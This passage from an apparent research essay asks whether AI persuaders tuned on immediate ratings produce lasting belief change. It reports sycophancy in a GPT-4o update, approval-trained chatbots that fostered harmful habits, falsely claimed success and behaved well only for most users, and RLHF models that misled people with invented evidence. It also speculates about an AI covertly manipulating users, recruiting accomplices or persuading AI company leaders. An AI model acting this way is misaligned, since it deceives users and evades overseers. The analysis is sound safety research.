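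| Comparison | Immediate difference | Later difference | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and human persuaders, after five to ten months | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.27 |
| AI conversation and written AI message, after one month | 2.7 points | 0.2 points | 0.07 |

Both shares are positive but small, so the method with the better immediate score was also slightly better later. The American television adverts seem to support the by-product view less, because those with larger same-day effects did not have larger final effects. These are only three comparisons, and the methods and settings differed in many ways, so the slope among thousands of drafts by one AI could be quite different.

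A modest search most likely produces some lasting belief change as a by-product. But these comparisons are weak evidence about a search through a million drafts, because it could find kinds of messages that no experiment has tried.

### Measurements that would decide

The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to chatbots that choose each reply from 1, 12, 100 or 1,000 drafts, all using the same predicted rating, and to measure people's views right after the conversation and again three months later. If the three-month effect keeps rising with the number of drafts, selecting for the immediate response also produces lasting change. If it levels off while the immediate effect keeps rising, the extra drafts add only short-lived change. If it falls, choosing from more drafts weakens the lasting effect, and the results would show roughly where the decline begins.

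Researchers could also test many fixed messages and estimate the slope directly. They should use different people for the immediate and later ratings, so that one person's misreporting can't affect both. They should also include mediocre messages. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, when the distributions are bell curves, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among the very highest scores, even while selection still improves the goal. Researchers who studied only the best messages could therefore find almost no relationship and wrongly conclude that the search had been useless.

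The average slope would still not reveal rare tricks. Gui and colleagues suggest ranking outputs by score and checking the true outcome at each rank, especially near the top. For persuasion, this would mean comparing the lasting effects of messages in the top 1 percent of immediate ratings with those of messages in the next few percent. If the lasting effect fell near the top, the persuader could limit the number of drafts, using half the data to choose the limit and the other half to check it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise argues that performance depends more on a score's accuracy among the best responses than on its average accuracy.

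Ideally, the later survey would come after participants had heard the other side, and would include a real choice such as a donation.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's starting views, researchers need about 3,500 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference. If 69 percent return, as in the longest AI follow-up, researchers would have to recruit about 5,100 per group, or more than 20,000 for all four search strengths. Comparing only 1 draft with 1,000 would halve that number, but if searching helped up to 100 drafts and then did harm, the comparison could show no difference.

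## What have persuaders trained on immediate responses learned?

Researchers have trained several AI systems on immediate responses. The systems usually got better at earning the reward, whether by giving more facts, agreeing with the user or pressing for a decision, but none of the studies shows that the gains last. Nobody has yet measured how a persuader's lasting effect changes as its search gets stronger.

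### A chatbot that sent its most persuasive draft

The nearest thing to a real test is the reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues made by training a copy of GPT-4o on conversations from their first experiment. At every turn of each conversation, they had the model predict from the messages so far how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, they also had it predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the chatbot's latest message a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation (for example, for enjoyment and for feeling understood).

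In two later experiments, the reward model chose each reply from 12 or 20 drafts. The researchers also tried imitation, training open-source models to copy 9,270 of the most successful earlier conversations. These are the changes compared with the same models without the extra training, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | Persuasive effect, in points | Factual claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
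|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two open-source models, 12 drafts | +2.3 (1.9 to 2.8) | +1.15 (1.00 to 1.31) | −2.2 (−3.1 to −1.3) |
| Reward model, three commercial models, 12 drafts | −0.1 (−1.1 to 0.9) | +0.11 (−0.35 to 0.58) | −1.2 (−3.2 to 0.8) |
| Reward model, four commercial models, 20 drafts | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) | +0.32 (−0.01 to 0.65) | −0.3 (−1.1 to 0.5) |
| Imitation, two open-source models | +0.3 (−0.2 to 0.7) | +0.42 (0.26 to 0.58) | +4.9 (4.0 to 5.8) |

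The open-source models had an average effect of 7.3 points without the reward model, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. The smaller of the two, which can run on a laptop, went from 5.9 to 9.0 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The commercial models averaged 9.8 points without the reward model and gained about 0.6 points overall with it.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their drafts were more alike. This fits the selection formula in the previous section, since a search gains little from choosing among nearly identical drafts. They also think a reward model could do better. All the drafts at a given turn followed the same instructions, so the search could not choose between, say, a story and a set of statistics.

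That is plausible, but instructions alone can have about as large an effect as training. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

Imitation probably failed because of how the researchers chose the conversations to copy. They took the quarter in which people's final ratings most exceeded what their starting views and personal details predicted. But a person's rating moves for many reasons besides the chatbot's skill, so many of these conversations probably scored well by luck, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations, including the unsuccessful ones, so its scores were more likely to reflect skill.

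### Was it just more facts?

The reward model preferred replies with more factual claims in them, and people who talked to the open-source models with selection felt they had learned slightly more. Hackenburg and colleagues regard information as the main source of AI's persuasive power. Comparing eight sets of instructions, they estimate that each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But at that rate the extra claims explain little of what the reward model gained for the open-source models:

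$$1.15 \times 0.30 \approx 0.35 \text{ points, out of } 2.32$$

That is about 15 percent of the gain. The true share could be higher, because a claim picked by the reward model may persuade more than an average one. But the models trained by imitation also made more claims and were not clearly more persuasive, so most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims. The experiments do not identify what it was, but it may have been choosing claims that answered the person's objection, or a more agreeable tone.

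Personal information about participants did little to improve the reward model's results. For a random half of participants, the model received details such as their age, politics and trust in AI, along with their reasons for their initial view. This added about 0.9 points with the open-source models, barely distinguishable from zero, and made no clear difference with the commercial models. These results give only weak support to the argument that better models of people will lead to much better manipulation, although a few survey answers provide only a limited description of a person.

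Accuracy probably fell because the search selected persuasive replies and the score didn't penalise errors, rather than because the search favoured false claims. When the researchers told the larger open-source model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

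Newer models may avoid this trade-off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* used models from 2025 and earlier. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in those experiments, and 95.7 percent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This is only one model, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a current model to maximise ratings.

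A preference for facts could hurt a persuader who wants action, because facts about the issue brought in the fewest signatures in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A reward model trained on ratings would probably have steered the chatbot towards using facts. A campaign that wanted signatures would have done better to train the model on signatures.

### Systems trained on approval

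The largest jump in persuasiveness in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* came from OpenAI's training of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably about the same size. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could only observe the result, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the training rewarded persuasiveness, user approval or something else.

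Companies commonly train chatbots on approval, which differs from persuasion. A persuader has to get people to adopt an assigned position, but a chatbot trained on approval can earn reward by supporting whatever the user already thinks. The result is sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement.

A month after that March version, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that set off the argument about superhuman persuasion described earlier. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The new version praised poor ideas and endorsed people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping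 sycophancy in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version.

This is the clearest case of a real product going wrong because of an immediate score. But we can learn little about persuasion from it, since the chatbot wasn't steering users towards any view of its own. If anything, it would have made people more confident in what they already believed.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, had reported similar problems the year before in chatbots trained on approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage harmful habits and to report success at tasks that had failed. When only a small minority of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. The bad behaviour could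 then easily go unnoticed in an average across all users.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way of training a model on people's judgements. After this training, the models were no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but people with limited time to check the answers accepted more of the wrong ones. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write programs whose faults were harder to find.

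Wen and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of these to belief, because people ended up believing something false. How long they would keep believing it depends on whether anything exposes the mistake. A faulty program usually fails when someone uses it, but a reader who accepts a wrong summary of a story may never find out.

### Practising on simulated listeners

Human reactions are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers train persuaders against other language models that play the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base their approach on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader chooses a rule for what to reveal, and a rational listener who knows the rule updates their belief and acts.

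Suppose 30 percent of a dealer's used cars are sound, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. With no further information, the buyer buys nothing. Now suppose the dealer recommends every sound car and three in seven of the unsound ones. He recommends 60 percent of his cars, and half of those are sound, so the buyer is willing to buy any car he recommends, even knowing exactly how he chooses them.

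The buyer's belief has not risen on average. It is 50 percent for the recommended cars and zero for the rest, which still averages 30 percent. This is true of any rule the dealer could choose. If $\mu_0$ is the listener's starting belief and $\mu$ is their belief after a message, then

$$E[\mu] = \mu_0$$

With a fully rational listener, then, a persuader can greatly increase action but can't shift average belief. But real listeners seldom know a persuader's rule, and the ratings in earlier sections show that persuaders shift people's average views.

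Cheng and You took claims from online debates and rewarded the persuader for how far the listener's final stance moved towards the claim. A small model with about 3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) improved significantly and became comparable to much larger models. The improvement carried over to listeners played by other models. None of the listeners were human. The researchers recruited 45 people, but only to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener changed its stance in a reasonable way. A simulated listener can seem reasonable to a reader and still be persuaded by arguments that would not persuade a real person.

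Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built a more elaborate simulation. Each listener has a hidden reason to resist, such as a firm conviction, mixed feelings, a dislike of pressure or a threat to their identity. In one scenario, a hospital manager has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. The listener can accept, accept on one condition, refuse or leave the matter undecided.

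The persuader, a model with 4 billion parameters, earns most of its reward from that final decision (from +3 for acceptance to −3 for refusal) and from another model's judgement of its technique. It also earns something at every turn. After each reply, the software puts three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the listener and reads the probability of each answer directly from the model. If $p_k^{\text{yes}}$ and $p_k^{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities for question $k$, the listener's "belief" after turn $t$ is

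$$B_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(p_{t,k}^{\text{yes}} - p_{t,k}^{\text{no}}\right)$$

and the reward for that turn is $(B_t - B_{t-1})/2$. Added up over a conversation of $T$ turns, these rewards come to $(B_T - B_0)/2$, so the persuader gains nothing by dragging the conversation out.

The method worked well in the simulation. These are the results on 120 new scenarios:

| Persuader | Accepted | Accepted on a condition | Undecided | Refused |
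|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Trained on the belief reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained on the final decision and technique | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the best commercial model that Liu and colleagues tested, won full acceptance in 25.8 percent of the scenarios. The trained persuader also beat the other models they tested when newer models played the listener, though its success rate varied from 45 to 75 percent depending on the listener.

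Most of the improvement came from getting undecided listeners to decide. The trained persuader typically began by asking about the listener's concerns, then offered a detailed plan and asked for a commitment. Liu and colleagues' prompt advised every persuader to ask about concerns before arguing and to build a case before making the request, and the technique score rewards asking first. They nonetheless describe the sequence as something the model acquired without explicit instruction. Training seems to have made the model much better at following the prompt's advice, which is useful but less surprising than if the model had discovered the sequence itself.

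The reward does not depend on whether the persuader's figures are true or whether it could keep its promises. The simulated listener is instructed to hold out until it gets concrete evidence or a workable plan. A persuader that learned to invent convincing details would therefore score well, and the listener could not check them.

### When the belief score and the decision disagreed

Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the belief reward, which produced a small example of Goodhart's law. At their best, persuaders trained with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 won full acceptance in 35.8, 52.5 and 30.0 percent of the scenarios, respectively. The persuader with a weight of 1 raised the listener's belief score as high as the one with a weight of 0.5 did, but it got far fewer commitments.

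Its acceptance rate on the new scenarios also fell from 25.0 to 17.5 percent between steps 60 and 80, while its rate on the training scenarios rose. Anyone who chose among the three by their training results would have picked this one. Each weight had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

To find out why, the researchers sorted the persuaders' 5,108 messages into 13 kinds of conversational move. The ranking of moves by their effect on acceptance had almost no correlation (0.001) with the ranking by their effect on the belief score. Spelling out who would do what by when raised the chance of acceptance by 16.4 points, more than any other move, but ranked last for the belief score. Asking about the listener's concerns ranked first for the belief score and had no clear effect on acceptance.

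The wording of the three questions probably explains some of this. Two are about whether the persuader understands the listener's worries and is persuasive. Only the third is about whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The "belief" reward therefore largely measures approval, which a persuader who listens well can earn without making the listener any more likely to agree.

The pattern also resembles the petition experiments, where plans worked better than facts. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated listener was instructed not to accept vague promises, so a detailed plan was bound to do well with it. The next section discusses whether simulated listeners can predict how real people respond.

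### Did any of the gains last?

None of these systems was rewarded for anything that happened after the conversation, and none of the studies shows a lasting gain from the training. The one-month follow-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* covers only conversations held before any chatbot used the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Science* that December. The published version and its supplement contain no later follow-up.

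The reward model added 2.3 points to the open-source models' effect. As a rough guess, about 0.9 of those points would remain after a month if they faded like the rest of the effect in the first experiment. About 0.3 would remain after five to ten months if they faded as in the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, where AI kept 14 percent of its effect. The real figures could be higher if the search found better arguments, or zero if it mostly found ways to make agreeing more pleasant.

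The experiment could have detected the expected gain at one month by re-contacting half the people in this comparison. On the same assumptions as in the previous section, detecting 0.9 points would take about 4,300 people per group, and the experiment had nearly 10,000 in each. Detecting 0.3 points many months later would take more than 30,000 per group, so a single study is unlikely to settle whether the gain lasts that long.

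Approval-trained systems provide evidence only of what people liked or accepted at the time. Simulated listeners can't show whether a belief lasts either, because the simulation ends with the conversation. A simulated doctor who agrees to a new protocol never uses it on a patient, defends it to colleagues or reconsiders it the following week.

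## Could an AI optimize for lasting change instead?

A capable persuader could notice that agreement fades and try to predict which message will still have an effect in a year, rather than which will raise a rating today. An AI with many users could probably learn to do this for ordinary opinions, though slowly. Learning how to get people to do rare and dangerous things would be much harder, because the AI would have hardly any examples.

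### Waiting for the later rating

The obvious method is to use the later rating as the score. Suppose a persuader compares two messages whose true effects differ by $\delta$ points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, it needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people per message, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ratings after adjusting for people's starting views. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, detecting a 3-point difference on the day takes about 390 people per message.

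In the longest follow-up, the AI's average effect shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 points. If the difference between the two messages shrinks in proportion, only 0.44 points of it will remain, and the required sample grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{12.9}{1.9}\right)^2 \approx 46$$

The persuader then needs about 18,000 people per message. If 69 percent come back, as in that follow-up, it has to start with about 26,000.

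Outside events further increase the number of people needed. Over ten months people read the news, change jobs and argue with their relatives, so their starting views predict their later ratings less well. If this raised $\sigma$ from 15 to 20 points, the persuader would have to recruit about 47,000 people per message. Events can also change which message is better. An argument that relies on a minister's promise may do best in the test and then become useless when the minister breaks the promise.

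The factor of 46 is very rough. The confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which gives factors from about 1,000 down to 15. Differences between messages may also shrink faster or more slowly than the average effect. The AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 5.6 to 1.5 points, which implies a factor of only 14.

A large AI company could probably afford to collect enough conversations. The reward model described earlier was trained on 56,283 conversations, and 46 times as many would be about 2.6 million. That many 14-minute conversations would cost about £7 million at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, plus the cost of the follow-up surveys. Recruiting enough people would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many as their survey panel, schedule and budget allowed, which came to 6,923 participants across four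 experiments.

The delay is harder to avoid. A persuader that optimizes for same-day ratings can use today's results tomorrow, while one that waits ten months for each result completes six rounds in five years. It can test many messages at once or start a new round every month, but it always learns from conversations held ten months earlier.

A persuader could compromise by measuring after one month instead of ten. People in the GPT-4o experiment had kept about 39 percent of the effect after one month, so a one-month test needs only about seven times as many people as a same-day test. But the persuader then has to know whether the message that works best after one month will still work best after ten.

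### Estimating the later effect from early signs

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether a cancer drug extends life but can't wait for survival data. They often measure tumour size instead. Tumour size is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one estimate. The method needs two sets of data. In the first, researchers know people's early measurements and their eventual outcome, and they use these to learn how one predicts the other. The second is a new experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment but have only the early measurements. If $S$ is the early measurements, $X$ is what researchers knew about the person beforehand, and $Y$ is the eventual outcome, the surrogate index is

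$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose old follow-up data show that each extra point on the same-day rating predicts 0.05 points after ten months, and each extra point on a one-week rating predicts 0.4. A persuader could then compare two new messages after only a week (all the numbers are invented):

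| | Same-day effect | One-week effect | Predicted ten-month effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 points | 4 points | 2.2 points |
| Message B | 9 points | 6 points | 2.9 points |

A search on same-day ratings would choose A, and a search on the index would choose B.

The estimate is correct only under strong assumptions. One is the Prentice criterion, named after a statistician who proposed it in 1989. Once we know someone's early measurements and background, learning which treatment they received must tell us nothing more about their eventual outcome:

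$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the treatment and $\perp$ means "is independent of". For persuasion, the assumption means that two similar people who rate a road charge at 70 on the day and 62 a week later must have the same expected rating next year, even if a good argument persuaded one and a charming chatbot persuaded the other. That seems doubtful. The persuader could make it more plausible by also measuring whether people remember the reasons, can answer an objection or have told a friend.

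The early measurements must also predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, a condition Athey and colleagues call comparability. A persuader that learned its weights from conversations about road charges could easily mispredict the outcome of conversations about immigration.

The method has worked well in at least one demanding test. Athey and colleagues used a job-training experiment that followed people in four parts of California for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and used the other three places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later outcomes. Their estimate from six quarters of data was close to Riverside's actual nine-year effect on employment. Its standard error was 35 percent smaller, about the same gain in precision as having 2.4 times as many participants.

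*Estimating long term treatment effects* reports a broader test of the surrogate index on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some of the effect worked through outcomes that weren't measured early on. The index's standard errors were about half as large as those from the real long-term results. An underestimate that was the same for every message would not change how a persuader ranked them, but the persuader would tend to overlook messages that worked in ways its early measurements didn't capture.

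### When a good early sign misleads

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. The drug was approved because patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that it significantly increased deaths.

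A chatbot could produce the same pattern by telling people that the council will decide on the road charge tomorrow, when no decision is due for a year. The false deadline raises agreement that day and a week later, and people who agree after a week usually still agree after ten months. But these people eventually discover the lie and become more hostile to the charge than if the chatbot had never spoken to them. The early ratings miss this effect because they are collected before anyone discovers the lie.

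The weights can also be wrong because people differ. Someone who already worries about traffic is easier to persuade today and more likely to support the charge next year, whatever the chatbot says. The index would then count that later support as an effect of the message. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes surrogates overstate long-term effects.

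The persuader can't easily check for these problems in advance. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can test the Prentice criterion only when they have treatments, early measurements and final outcomes for the same people. So the persuader has to run at least some long experiments before it can trust the short ones.

Optimization makes the difficulty worse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop participant's example of a company that finds that users active after seven days tend to be active after sixty. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but it no longer predicts later activity as it did in the old data. Likewise, a persuader scored on one-week ratings could learn to send a friendly reminder on day six, so causal Goodhart can recur even with a later proxy.

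### What online companies have found

Online companies have the most practical experience with this problem. They routinely run A/B tests, which show different versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users. Most tests last days or weeks, but the companies care about users and revenue over months or years.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", the way users learn to ignore adverts. Short tests might suggest that showing more adverts earns more money. To find the lasting effect, the researchers showed two groups different adverts, usually for about three months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned during the first period.

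Researchers at Google found that good adverts made people more willing to click later and poor ones made them less willing. They built a model that predicts this change from the quality of the adverts and used it to set a long-term goal for the advertising system. Google also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. This is a real example of a company changing its behaviour because it replaced a short-term score with a better one. But each long study gave the model only one data point, so the team had "extremely small data at Google".

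Later work suggests that short-term results are often a good enough guide to long-term ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Much of that agreement may come from changes that had no clear effect at either time. The early predictions identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days.

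Companies can also improve their proxies by studying old experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to justify a new proxy for its long-term goal, then calculated that proxy for 257 tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers optimized a customer-targeting rule on one to six months of revenue, but it did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. With only one month of data, a surrogate index gave a good estimate of the effect on 18-month revenue.

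Sigerson and colleagues bring together the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that changes with good short-term effects seldom have bad long-term ones, and that elaborate surrogate measures often do little better than an early measurement of the outcome itself. They thought published research exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make more interesting papers.

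The exceptions are relevant to persuasion because many involve low-quality material with immediate appeal. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including its rule against clickbait, from the news feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Flattery and false urgency from a chatbot could follow a similar pattern.

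This experience supports the view that optimizing modestly for immediate responses usually produces some lasting gain as well. But in most of these tests, users kept receiving the new version, so the effect did not have to last without the treatment, as it must after a fifteen-minute persuasive conversation. Google's studies of ads blindness are the closest match because they measured what remained after the groups stopped being treated differently.

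### How well can models predict a change of mind?

A sufficiently capable AI might not need its own experiments to learn what tends to change people's minds lastingly. It could work this out from diaries, biographies, years of online arguments and the research on persuasion. It would at least learn the main findings described earlier, such as that changes in opinion about a candidate fade faster than corrections of conspiracy beliefs. But choosing the best of a thousand drafts for a particular person requires much more precise predictions.

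*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested how well language models predict even immediate belief changes. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed a practical question with GPT-4o, and rated the belief again. Four models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the transcript. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46.

That is much better than chance but leaves a lot unexplained. GPT-4o, the most accurate model, had a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for every participant. Giving the models people's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference.

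The task was also easier than a persuader's in one respect, because the models could read everything the participant had written during the conversation, while a persuader has to predict how someone will react to a message before sending it.

In other respects, the test understates what an AI could do. The models are now old, and nobody had trained them for this task. A persuader that only wants the message that works best on average also doesn't need to predict each individual accurately, because many individual errors cancel out. But errors that depend on the kind of message don't cancel out, and accuracy varied with the kind of conversation. GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54 when the chatbot used personal information to pursue a harmful aim, while the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34 when it used that information to pursue a benign aim.

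Software that looks for manipulation was even less useful for predicting belief change. Of the nine existing measures the researchers tried, including checks for deception and manipulative tactics, only a general rating of persuasiveness was clearly related to how far beliefs moved, with a correlation of just 0.14.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Predicting lasting change requires data on the same people over time. *Talk2AI* provides some from four weekly sessions in which 770 people discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each session, they rated how strongly they still held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

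People mostly stayed close to their earlier answers, typically moving about 10 points from one week to the next. Carrillo and colleagues found that participants who began with strong convictions rarely lost them, while reports of changed views varied more. An AI trained on answers to "how much did this change your mind?" would therefore risk optimizing for reported change rather than lasting change.

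Carrillo and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from their background, personality, trust in AI and the text of the conversations. Their best models explained 34 percent of the variation in reported opinion change, 26 percent in conviction and 24 percent in the imaginary donation. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of reported change. A persuader could use this result to choose whom to approach, but would learn little from it about what to tell them.

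In a second analysis, the measured features explained about 17 percent of the variation in reported opinion change. Allowing for each person's typical level of reported change raised this to 55 percent. An AI could therefore learn something from a user's past answers that it couldn't learn from a personality test. But some of the consistency in a person's answers may only reflect how they use a rating scale, since some people favor high numbers and others stay near the middle.

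The data can't show how persuasive the chatbots were or how long any change lasted, because there was no control group and no survey after the final session. The platform also told the AI to point out fallacies in the participant's argument, without giving it a position to promote. The minority of participants who completed all four sessions may be unusually patient with chatbots.

### Better simulated people

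An AI could also practise on simulated people, as some of the persuaders in the previous section did, but language models may be too rational to simulate people well. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models play a court that hears evidence from real trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Without special instructions, large models changed their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, while people often deviate from it systematically.

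Cheng and colleagues therefore gave the simulated court equations for these deviations. One, from the economist David Grether, can be written in terms of the odds of guilt:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{old odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

A perfectly rational listener has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A rational juror's belief rises to 63 percent. If $\beta$ is 0.5, so that the juror gives the evidence too little weight, it rises only to 46 percent. A prosecutor who had practised only on rational jurors would overestimate how much the evidence had persuaded this one.

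Large models could follow such equations when told to, and training helped smaller models do the same. Small models that practised persuading a variety of simulated listeners changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only on rational listeners, even when GPT-5-mini played the listener. Nobody tested these models on humans. The equations also have no term for time. Researchers could make belief changes fade in the simulation, but they would need follow-up data from real people to know by how much.

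### Large services and rare acts

The companies that run popular chatbots are in a much better position than academic researchers to measure lasting change, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and many come back for months. Comparing the effects of two messages after ten months would require about 52,000 people under the earlier assumptions, or about one in 10,000 users of a service with 500 million.

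Companies and researchers have also run long experiments on such services before. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis measured long-term effects using a group of Facebook users from whom the company had withheld adverts for years. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that at least seven have tested a single feature for three months or more. The researchers note that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

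But data collected on users over many months don't necessarily measure their beliefs. Companies record whether people return and what they pay, and a system trained on those outcomes would learn to keep customers. To learn about beliefs, it would have to ask users their opinions again or infer them from later conversations. People who stopped using the service would disappear from the data. An AI secretly optimizing for lasting belief change would also need access to the records and a way to vary its messages without the company noticing.

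Conversations labelled with their effects would be useful for training an AI to change beliefs lastingly. The UK AI Security Institute did not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive AI. A large service could produce its own labelled conversations.

Effects on rare acts are harder to detect. In the earlier bell-curve example, persuasion raised the number of people willing to commit an extreme act from about 13 to 41 in 10,000. Detecting even this tripling would take more than 5,000 people per group, so an AI comparing two ways of asking would have to ask more than 10,000 people to commit a serious crime. If 1 percent of them reported the request, there would be over 100 reports.

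The AI could study harmless acts instead, such as signing a petition or keeping a small secret. Sigerson and colleagues mention a mild version of this problem at travel companies, where people book trips so rarely that the companies have to look for other signs of intent. But those companies eventually see millions of bookings and can check the signs against them. The experts in the workshop also thought that surrogates work well only among similar experiments. They thought that even moving from notifications to the ranking of posts could be very misleading, which is a much smaller jump than moving from petitions to sabotage.

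Court records and spies' memoirs contain some real examples of people betraying their employers. An AI could get ideas for approaches from them, but they leave out most of the failed attempts and the people who were never caught, so it could not use them to estimate how often an approach works.

The lack of examples matters less if the AI needs only one accomplice and can try several people without being exposed. Large services have the most useful data for building a mass movement, since the AI can learn from the ordinary opinions of millions of people. The head of an AI company is harder to persuade. An AI could test arguments about road charges on 50,000 commuters, but only a few people run leading AI companies, and a clumsy attempt on one could alert the others.

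## What makes influence last, and could an AI supply it?

Influence lasts longest when something keeps supporting it after the first conversation, such as friends who share the new belief or a position that depends on it. Even captors who controlled almost everything in their prisoners' lives got far more compliance than conversion, and several of the few prisoners they converted gave up their new beliefs after going home. A chatbot that people consult every day can provide some of this continuing support, but it controls much less of their surroundings than a prison does.

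### Prisoners in Korea and China

During the Korean War, Chinese forces captured several thousand United Nations soldiers and tried to win them over to Communism. People in the West called this "brainwashing", and many feared that nobody could resist it. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners when they came home in 1953. In *Brainwashing* (1960), he reports that virtually none of the prisoners converted.

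Collaboration was much more common. Prisoners praised the Chinese Communists on the radio, signed peace petitions or confessed to germ warfare. Estimates of the share of American prisoners who collaborated at least once ran from 10 to 70 percent, depending on the definition of collaboration. Schein, as quoted on the blog Global Dashboard, said many of these acts seemed trivial to the men at the time.

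The prisoners had good reasons to cooperate without believing. More than 40 percent of them died in the first six months, and the Chinese gave extra food and medicine to men who helped. The lectures were often too crude to convince anyone. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. The captors also removed officers and natural leaders and recruited informers, until the men stopped trusting each other. The distrust made the camps easy to guard but gave prisoners few sincere converts to learn from. Chinese documents released since suggest that the army largely gave up on conversion after mid-1951, so the soldiers' experience doesn't show what a sustained effort would have achieved.

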